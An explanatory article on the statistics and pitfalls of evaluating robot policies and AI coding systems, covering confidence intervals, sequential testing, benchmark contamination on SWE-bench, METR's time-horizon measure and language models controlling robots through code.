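A policy's true success rate is the rate it would have over an unlimited number of trials under the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the trial results. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. For claims about reliability, the lower end of the range matters most, so a one-sided lower bound is often enough.

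The arithmetic is simplest when the robot never fails. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

**lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)**

For ten successes in ten trials, the lower bound is 74%, so a perfect score could come from a robot that fails a quarter of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the number of trials needed to support a success rate p, n = ln(0.05) / ln(p). Dividing 3 by the failure rate approximates n. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000.

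| Trials | Lower bound with no failures | Lower bound with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
| 299 | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's 19 successes in 20 attempts at putting a block in a bowl therefore support a success rate of at least 78%. The 1,000 straight successes in *RL-100* support a rate of at least about 99.7% for that mix of eight tasks.

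A robot needs to be much better than 99.9% reliable to have a good chance of passing a 99.9% test. Even at 99.99%, it would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. After one failure, it would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. At RoboDojo's pace of 180 trials in 3.4 hours, 2,995 trials would take about 57 hours. *Some notes on robot evaluations* (Paxton, 2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck," because getting a clear result takes so long once models work fairly well.

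### Successes spread over several tasks

When a policy has both successes and failures, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed success rate p̂ and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

**[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

In the July RoboDojo results, π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 physical trials, or 12.8%. The formula gives an interval of roughly 9% to 18%.

This calculation treats the 180 trials as alike, but they came from 18 tasks with ten trials each, and success rates can vary widely between tasks. *SLA* (2026) reports a newer policy that averaged 33.9% on the same benchmark. The policy stored an object in a safe in every trial but never made bread or capped the pen.

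The grouping matters most when somebody uses the average to predict performance on other, similar tasks. The benchmark is then a sample of only 18 tasks, because ten trials of capping a pen reveal little about how well a robot hangs up a mug. A simple correction is to calculate a success rate for each task and base the interval on how much those 18 rates vary. Two tasks produced 11 of π0.5's 23 successes, and at least six produced none. Even if the other successes were spread as evenly as possible, the interval would widen to about 4% to 21%.

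If the question is only how well π0.5 does on these exact 18 tasks, differences between tasks don't widen the interval. But the trials may still not be independent. For example, if a camera is slightly out of place for all ten trials of a task, those trials provide less information than ten independent ones.

### Comparing two policies

*FailBench* (2026), a study of automated judges of robot success, notes that developers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, which is usually too few to show with statistical confidence that one is better. The table shows roughly how many trials each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, assuming a conventional 5% significance test and unmatched trials.

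| True success rates | Trials needed per policy |
| --- | --- |
| 60% and 90% | 30 |
| 60% and 75% | 150 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |

Testing two policies from the same starting states can reduce the number of trials needed to detect a difference between them. Suppose an old and a new policy each attempt a task once from the same 50 starting layouts. Both succeed on 30 layouts, both fail on ten, only the new policy succeeds on nine, and only the old policy succeeds on one. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time. An analysis that ignored the matching would compare 39 successes with 31, and a difference at least that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

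Matching also prevents one policy from being tested on easier layouts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies with similar overall success rates, 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had been tested more often from the easy positions, it could have looked far better than the other.

The order of the trials matters too, because laboratory conditions change even when nobody intends it. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes about 33,000 trials in which two robots at Google moved foam dice between bins. The software and the learned model stayed the same for more than five months, yet the success rate in nearly every earlier period differed from that of the final two weeks by a statistically significant amount. Running more trials in each period would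 not have helped, because the conditions had changed. The false differences disappeared when the team assigned the same trials to groups at random.

A developer should therefore run both policies in the same sessions, in random order, instead of comparing a new result with an old published score. The policy in *SLA* succeeded in about 61 of 180 trials, compared with 23 for π0.5 in July. That gap of 21 percentage points (simple 95% interval: 13 to 30) is too large to be chance alone. But the results were published months apart, so changes in the equipment or setup could account for some of the gap.

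Scoring should also be blind, meaning that the people who reset the scene and judge the result don't know which policy is running. If software judges the videos instead, its errors can distort the score. For example, if a policy succeeds 20% of the time, and the software recognizes every success but mistakes 10% of failures for successes, the measured success rate would be 28%.

### Stopping early without fooling yourself

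An ordinary statistical test produces too many false positives if evaluators check the results as they come in and stop once the new policy is clearly ahead. False positives are cases where the test indicates an improvement that doesn't exist. If evaluators check five times at equal intervals, with a 5% false-positive rate at each check, the overall rate rises to about 14%.

Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, a paper for the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, introduce one called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, *X*, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies *X* by a factor that depends on the new policy's score, r₁, and the old policy's score, r₀, both between 0 and 1:

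**new X = old X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]**

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each result affects the total. The evaluator can adjust it using earlier results but must set it before seeing the next pair. If the new policy is no better than the old one, *X* does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as *X* reaches 20 while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

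For example, suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and each trial is scored as a success (1) or a failure (0). *X* grows by 50% each time only the new policy succeeds, is halved each time only the old policy succeeds, and doesn't change when they tie. Eight wins without a loss would take *X* to about 26, which is enough to stop. With one loss, the new policy would need ten wins.

Snyder and colleagues applied sequential tests to recorded trials from the Toyota Research Institute's comparison of pretrained and single-task policies. The original plan was 50 physical trials or 200 simulated ones per policy on each task. The table counts both policies' trials.

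| Setting | Original plan | Stopping early, success or failure only | Stopping early, progress scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical robots, five tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation, five tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

The results with progress scores come from N-SCORE, and those with only success or failure come from an earlier test called STEP. Progress scores reduced the number of trials needed because they also distinguish between policies that fail at different stages. On two physical tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, the tests reached a decision only with progress scores. On another physical task, no test reached a decision within the 50 trials per policy.

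On physical robots, an older sequential test needed only 260 trials with progress scores, so N-SCORE's formula wasn't the main reason for the reduction in trials. N-SCORE did better than the older test on data from RoboArena, where it separated four policies with 1,419 trials. The older test used 1,881 and still couldn't separate two of them.

The savings have a drawback, because a policy could win on progress scores by getting further into a task that it never finishes. The guarantee against false positives also assumes independent trials under consistent conditions, so sequential tests can't correct for a carelessly run experiment.

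### How results can mislead

Statistics can't correct for evidence that a developer leaves out or conditions that favor one policy. The table lists common problems and what would expose them.

| Problem | Evidence that would expose it |
| --- | --- |
| Selected videos | A log and video of every attempt, including failures |
| Sped-up footage | Unedited video with a visible clock |
| Hidden teleoperation | Control logs and a test supervised by outsiders |
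| Easy starting positions | Images of every starting layout and the rule for choosing them |
| Weak baselines | Results for a strong rival with the same data and tuning effort |
| Training on the test scene | A full description of the training data, and tests with new layouts |
| Choice of benchmark | Results on tests that somebody else chose |

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a video can show only the successful attempt. O'Shei describes the same selective reporting in research, where some write-ups include only the successful grasps.

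Reporting only the best of several versions can also inflate a score. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one 20 times. The highest score would average about 67% by luck. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing a version using one set of trials and reporting its results on a new set.

In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, robotics researcher Dipam Patel advises viewers to be very doubtful that a robot is working on its own unless its developers explicitly say so. Patel also recommends checking the playback speed, because companies sometimes show robots at two or four times normal speed. A 30-second clip played at four times speed shows two minutes of work.

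Training on the test scene is harder to spot. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with SimplerEnv, a simulated test for policies that normally learn from recordings of real robots. X-VLA, a broadly pretrained model with 900 million parameters, had succeeded in 92 of 96 trials. The team trained a tiny policy for each task, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions close to the test's. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. You can't tell from the score alone whether a policy generalized to the test or trained under similar conditions. Software benchmarks such as SWE-bench have a related problem when their solutions appear in training data.

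Hidden test layouts catch some of these cases but not all. *RoboColiseum* (2026), a simulated benchmark unrelated to RoboColosseum, gives each submission a new hidden set of layouts. The organizers look for large differences between a policy's scores on the hidden and official sets, but the paper doesn't measure how well this works. Both sets follow the same distribution, so the check should catch a policy that has memorized particular layouts but could miss one that has adapted to a narrow range of them.

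Jiang and colleagues found that kind of adaptation in CALVIN. Drawing new task sequences from the official generator changed the average number of completed tasks by no more than 0.11 out of 5. But the official test always places the blocks in the same positions, although their positions varied in training. When they moved the blocks to other positions within the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Good hidden tests therefore need more variation than the official test has.

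Some benchmarks are much easier than others to do well on without broad ability. Jiang and colleagues built a simple policy with only 90 million parameters that could not read instructions and instead looked up each task by number. It scored 92% to 100% on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, but only 19% on RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks where the best published policy scored 79%. The team tuned the policy separately for each group and reported its best version, which helped its scores. Even so, the result adds to the evidence from LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus that a policy can score high on LIBERO without understanding instructions.

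LIBERO was still very popular, with 79 papers reporting results on it in March 2026 alone. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the published averages were enough to show that each claimed new record was a statistically significant gain. They were enough for only 19.8% of the LIBERO claims, compared with 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Some of the other gains may be real, but the published averages don't prove it. The analysis also compared each new result with the previous record stated in the same paper, so a paper that overlooked a stronger earlier result could still count as having a significant gain.

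### Unfinished evaluations on RoboArena

In June 2026, the organizers of RoboArena, which relies on outside evaluators, said they had found evidence of manipulation. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) writes for the organizers that members of the robotics community had reported some of the evidence and that the organizers had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

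*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often didn't complete their assigned evaluations. The organizers later added markers to the leaderboard for models with few comparisons, which indicate limited data and don't imply cheating. Spirit AI's model, which was competing for first place, had one of these low-confidence rankings.

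Missing evaluations distort a score most when they are missing because of their results. Suppose two equally good policies are compared 100 times and each wins 50. If an evaluator abandons 20 of the comparisons that the first policy was losing, the record becomes 50 wins to 30. On the usual Elo scale, that would give the first policy a lead of about 89 points. Hiding the policies' names makes this kind of selective abandonment harder, but a team might still recognize its own policy by how the robot moves.

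Neither source shows that evaluators chose which comparisons to abandon in this way. The markers help readers notice scores based on little data, but they can't correct a biased sample. A stronger safeguard would be to publish every assignment, including unfinished ones, with the reason each ended.

### What a credible report must publish

- The task, success criteria and time limit, all set before testing.
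- The number of successes and trials for each task, with confidence intervals. NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, for example, lists "98 / 420" beside a success rate of 23.3%.
- The planned number of trials or the rule for stopping early.
- The robot, cameras and training data, including any data from the test scene.
- Images of the starting layouts and the method for choosing them.
- Unedited, real-time video of every attempt, with every intervention marked.
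- The scoring method, and whether the people resetting and scoring knew which policy was running.
- Results for a strong competing policy under the same conditions.
- For a claim of human parity, a person's results on the same tasks and measures.

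## How robot tests compare with SWE-bench and other software tests

A computer can restart a coding task from exactly the same point thousands of times and grade every answer, so software tests avoid many of the problems that make robot results uncertain. Software scores have still been misleading, and some of the reasons apply to robots too.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns past repairs to real software into test problems. The full set has 2,294 problems, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Each problem starts from an issue, a bug report or change request that was posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and that a programmer later resolved. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects.

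One issue concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login code searched the database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this issue as an example and explains how a trial works:

1. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's repository, meaning all its code, as it stood before the human fix.
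2. The system finds the cause and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The human patch for the Django issue added two lines that end the login attempt if the username or password is missing.
3. Grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the AI system never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else.
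4. The system solves the problem only if every test passes. It gets no partial credit.

In the first tests, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes and some issues were too vague, which may have lowered scores. In 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

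Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly. Claude models went from 33.4% to 93.9%, according to CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog. Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% in June 2026, according to a comparison in R&D World (2026).

### Why laboratories moved away from Verified

By then, OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores. In February 2026, the record was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. They audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults.

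Many of the faulty tests required details that were not in the issue. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of code has to start reading a certain kind of label. The tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the issue describes only one.

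The second problem was contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test problems or their solutions. The SWE-bench projects are public, and many AI developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details they could only have learned in training. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix exactly.

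These two findings make the highest scores hard to interpret. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A system that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it passed at least 59 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required or learned the answers in training, and the score doesn't show which.

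OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Some reject correct work, while others have such weak tests that an incomplete fix passes, so the faults can raise or lower a score.

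When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its table of coding results left out SWE-bench. These are three of the tests that *GPT-6 Astra* reports instead.

| Test | What the AI system does | Best score in OpenAI's table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by typing commands | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Completes long coding tasks written specially for the test | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
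| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Writes code that must meet professional quality standards | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) |

DeepSWE's new tasks reduce the risk of contamination, but there are only 113 of them. One attempt at each would leave a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is much larger than the gaps between four of the six models in OpenAI's table, which scored between 72.7% and 74.1%. Vellum, a company that makes AI development tools, also notes that the leading models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

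### METR's time horizon

A percentage score stops being useful once systems solve nearly everything on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The system's own working time doesn't count.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a certain type of program, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up software that tests financial trades, takes about eight hours.

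The team first timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. The AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

**P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))**

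Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ, which is also used in RoboArena's rankings, equals 0.5 at zero, so the system has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*.

Suppose a system succeeds in 77% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 23% at four-hour tasks. The best fit is *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. To find the 80% horizon, set the left side to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

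**t = 60 / 2^(ln(4) / 0.6) ≈ 12 minutes**

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate.

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds |

The gap between this hypothetical system's 50% and 80% horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Very high success rates matter most for a robot working without supervision, but they didn't have enough data to measure horizons confidently at rates such as 95%, so the 99% figure is the least reliable one in the table.

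On the original tasks, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's January 2026 update, which used an expanded set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months before Opus 4.6.

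Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the model succeeded at most of the tasks available. The human times for long tasks were also more likely to be guesses. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks in the original set that determined the results took people eight hours or less. With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis had large effects. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a March 2026 METR post.

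METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published results from them in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon shrinks in the same proportion, so the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's strongest testers did the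 hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

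Who is timed matters as much in software tests as in robot tests. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio applied generally, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

### Software and robot tests compared

| Feature | Software tests | Physical robot tests |
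| --- | --- | --- |
| Grading | Automatic, but some tests are faulty | Usually people watching the robot or a video |
| Cost per trial | Often a few dollars of computing, sometimes much more | Use of a robot and a person's time |
| Time per trial | Minutes to hours | About a minute on RoboDojo with π0.5 |
| Resetting | A computer restores the original files | Somebody puts the objects back |
| Parallel runs | As many as the budget allows | One per robot or workstation |
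| Repeatability | Same starting point, though the model's answers vary | Layout, lighting and wear all vary |
| Human baseline | Often completion times, less often success rates | Teleoperators in some tests, none in many |
| Contamination | Solutions on the public web | Training on the test's own scenes or layouts |
| Hardware dependence | Very little | Arm, gripper, sensors and cameras all affect the score |

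Automatic grading has probably done the most to speed up software research, because developers can use the same grader for training and testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that passed more likely. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other skills may not have sped up as much. Robots can learn this way in simulation, as Tang and colleagues' model did, but a physical robot needs a person, extra sensors or a reliable automated judge to decide whether each attempt worked.

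Software trials can be expensive and slow. Four models on DeepSWE cost an average of $2.82 to $9.48 per attempt, according to *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. On a broader set of tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). By comparison, a RoboDojo trial with π0.5 took 68 seconds, including the reset.

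Software tests are faster because many trials can run in parallel. If 500 coding tasks took 45 minutes each, a laboratory with enough computers could finish them all in about 45 minutes. A single robot would need more than nine hours for 500 RoboDojo trials. To finish those in 45 minutes, the laboratory would need about 13 identical robots and people to reset the objects.

The difference is larger when tests are repeated to make the results reliable. Running o3 64 times on each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems takes 32,000 attempts. The same number of RoboDojo trials would take one robot 25 days of continuous running. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 trials of each policy, or roughly 56 hours on one robot for both. Developers who can't test for that long may discard small improvements or keep changes that don't help.

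Resets also limit how much a robot can practice. A coding system that deletes all its files by mistake can start again from a saved copy a moment later. When a robot drops a part under the table, it usually has to wait for somebody to pick it up, so laboratories can't leave it to practice unattended overnight.

A computer can restore the starting files exactly, so researchers can change one feature of a coding system and attribute a consistent difference in results to that change. They still need repeated runs because the same model can give different answers to the same problem. With physical robots, the test conditions change too, as Google's trials showed, so teams often have to retest old policies.

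Laboratories use different robots, which makes it harder for them to build on each other's work. A software patch that passes its tests on one properly configured computer should pass on another, but a robot policy trained with one gripper and camera position may fail with different equipment. Robot teams therefore spend some of their time adapting and retraining policies that already worked elsewhere.

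Contamination is often a worse problem for software tests than for robot tests. A model can accidentally be trained on the solution to a public coding problem, and reproducing that text may be enough to solve it. A robot can't plug in a charger just by reproducing a memorized solution, because it still has to handle the exact positions and contact forces. Robot scores can still mislead without leaked answers, as LIBERO's did.

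### Passing a test and doing useful work

SWE-bench checks whether a patch passes the tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the project and will cause problems later.

In METR's March 2026 review, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) examined 296 AI-written patches (The Decoder). They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score (daily.dev). Some patches had poor code quality or broke other parts of the project, and some failed to fix the original problem despite passing the tests.

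METR included human-written patches as a control, because maintainers don't always agree about what to accept. After adjusting for this, it still found that about half of the passing AI patches would be rejected. Unlike a human programmer, the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Their patches also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer systems may do better. METR presents the result as a warning about how people read benchmark scores, not as a fundamental limit on AI.

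Newer results also show how much the grading standard matters. Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, a different version of FrontierCode from the one in OpenAI's table (The Decoder). FrontierCode's tasks also differ from Pro's, so its higher quality standards explain only part of the gap.

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each averaging 65%. In the November round, which covered six models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results (Hong, 2026).

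Those averages are progress scores, and none of the six models fully met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. The tasks sample only one research group's work, but a test with a single correct answer can easily miss these weaknesses.

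METR's November results support this. Models kept improving quickly at tasks that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Why 80% doesn't mean the same thing on every test

Human results differ so much between these tests that an 80% score can be well below human performance on one and well above it on another.

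| Test | Human result | What 80% would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboDojo, physical tasks | Expert teleoperators: 100% | Failing one trial in five where the operators never failed |
| RoboDojo, simulated tasks | Expert teleoperators: 76% | Slightly above the operators |
| METR's longer software tasks | Professionals: 51% of attempts | Well above the professionals' average |
| SWE-bench Verified | No success rate for people working under the test's rules | Distance from a person unknown |

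The 51% comes from Kwa and colleagues, whose testers succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks that weren't very short. They estimated how long each task takes from the successful attempts only. On SWE-bench, the original programmers' patches pass because the benchmark's developers chose problems and tests to match them, so this doesn't show how often another programmer would pass if they saw only the issue.

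Time horizon estimates can also depend heavily on the human baseline. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes measuring the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses the human one. With METR's recorded baselines, Claude Opus 4.5's curve crossed the human curve at 444 billion minutes, far beyond any task length METR had tested. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point would fall to 36 minutes.

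Failures also have different consequences in software, where a programmer can discard a bad patch before anyone uses it and ask for another. Retries raise the success rate, but by less than they would if attempts were independent, because a system often fails repeatedly on the same hard problems. On SRE-Bench, a test of analyzing programs without their source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Independent attempts would have brought that to about 96%.

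Retrying also requires a way to recognize failure, which software tests often provide, though imperfectly. A robot may not detect that a plug is only halfway in, and its first attempt may have bent the plug or knocked it to the floor. An 80% success rate can therefore be useful in software, where people review the output, but a robot with the same rate would need somebody nearby for much of the day.

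### What robotics can copy

Robot benchmarks can draw their tasks from work that people needed to do, as SWE-bench does. Many now use tasks that researchers thought would make a good test. Factories, warehouses and care homes could supply recordings of real jobs, including the awkward cases, and evaluators could turn these into tasks with fixed starting layouts and clear success criteria.

RoboDojo's hidden layouts show that keeping some tests secret is also practical. Organizers should replace these tests regularly, since developers can learn about them from repeated submissions. Organizers could also audit the tasks that every policy fails, as OpenAI did with coding problems, to find broken equipment, impossible layouts or faulty demonstrations.

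METR's method of timing many people is also worth copying, although the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for robots. Capping a pen takes a person a couple of seconds, but none of the ten policies in RoboDojo's July results could do it.

Physical tests can't match the perfect resets, nearly unlimited parallel runs or hardware independence of software tests. Image matching, automatic reset machines and larger groups of identical robots would reduce these differences, but objects would still wear out and grippers would still slip. For routine comparisons during development, simulation remains the closest substitute.

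## Testing language models that control robots through code

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra outscored all 40 public policies on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, although the team had not trained it on the robot or the tasks. Two months earlier, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on robots ranging from an arm to a four-legged walker. On 40 LIBERO tasks, where VLAs typically score above 95%, the language models succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts.

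Astra had the highest success rate on RoboDojo, but it was only 22.5%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored from 0% to 97%, depending on the test.

### How the control loop works

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on all 42 simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each. A trial repeats four steps, up to 100 times:

1. The model receives the instruction, a description of how the task is scored, images from three cameras, the positions of the grippers and joints, and the number of movement steps left.
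2. It calls a function named `move_eef` with a target position, angle or opening for one or both grippers. It can also give up.
3. Ordinary software checks the target, works out the joint movements and sends them to the robot 25 times a second. If the target is impossible, the model gets an error message and chooses another.
4. The model receives new images and a measurement of how far each gripper ended up from its target, then chooses the next movement.

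Other setups involve more programming. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra first wrote a control program for a physical two-armed robot, including the safety stops. The researchers then froze that program, and Astra used it to send one to three seconds of movement at a time. *HexaShell* (2026) gives the agent a set of functions to call from its own code. About 42% of the calls went to the movement function, `goto`, and 20% to `look`. In nine out of ten trials, the agent didn't need to write any image-processing code.

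The feedback in step 4 prevents a lot of wasted movement. RoboColiseum's organizers tested GPT-6 Astra with parts of the loop removed, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). With the full loop, it succeeded on 90% of a ten-task set and made 16.7 decisions per run. Without the measurement of movement errors, it succeeded on 80% and made 35.6 decisions per run. The average run also grew from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. With only ten tasks, the drop in success could be chance, but the doubling in decisions is less likely to be.

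Astra also did better with a record of its earlier actions. It completed a block-fitting task on all four layouts with the record, but on only two without it. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating nearly the same placing movement.

An agent can also learn from one trial to the next. 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* describes Manifold AI's system, which reviews its failed attempts and rewrites its own instructions. In one RoboDojo task, the robot must line up three blocks with a ruler within 200 movement steps. Exceeding the limit counts as a failure even if the blocks are straight, and the system averaged 215 steps at first. After revising its method, it finished within the limit on all eight of the same layouts, averaging 140 steps. On another task, the revised instructions also worked on three new layouts. The system's overall success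 rate on RoboDojo was 39.4%.

### What the supplied software does

A coding agent's score depends partly on the functions it can call. Zhang and colleagues left out functions for picking up and placing objects, because these would do part of the task for the model. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) measured how much such functions help by testing four agents on five RoboDojo tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks, with and without a set of ready-made tools.

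| Coding agent's model | Success rate without the tools | Success rate with the tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | 48% |

The tools helped the weakest model perform almost as well as two of the stronger ones. They included pouring and pick-and-place functions, which closely match the tested tasks, so the gain might be smaller on tasks their designers hadn't anticipated.

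The same model can therefore have several scores on the same benchmark. *HexaShell* lists RoboDojo success rates for GPT-6 Astra of 22.5% in the RoboDojo team's setup and, in a different setup, 35.7% without a demonstration and 47.2% with one. HexaShell itself reached 69.9%, close to the 76% that expert teleoperators scored on the simulated tasks and far above the 8.8% of the best policy in July. The best official entry, Q0-Preview, scored 68.9% on hidden layouts, but HexaShell's developers ran their own test on the public ones, so the one-point difference is no reason to prefer HexaShell.

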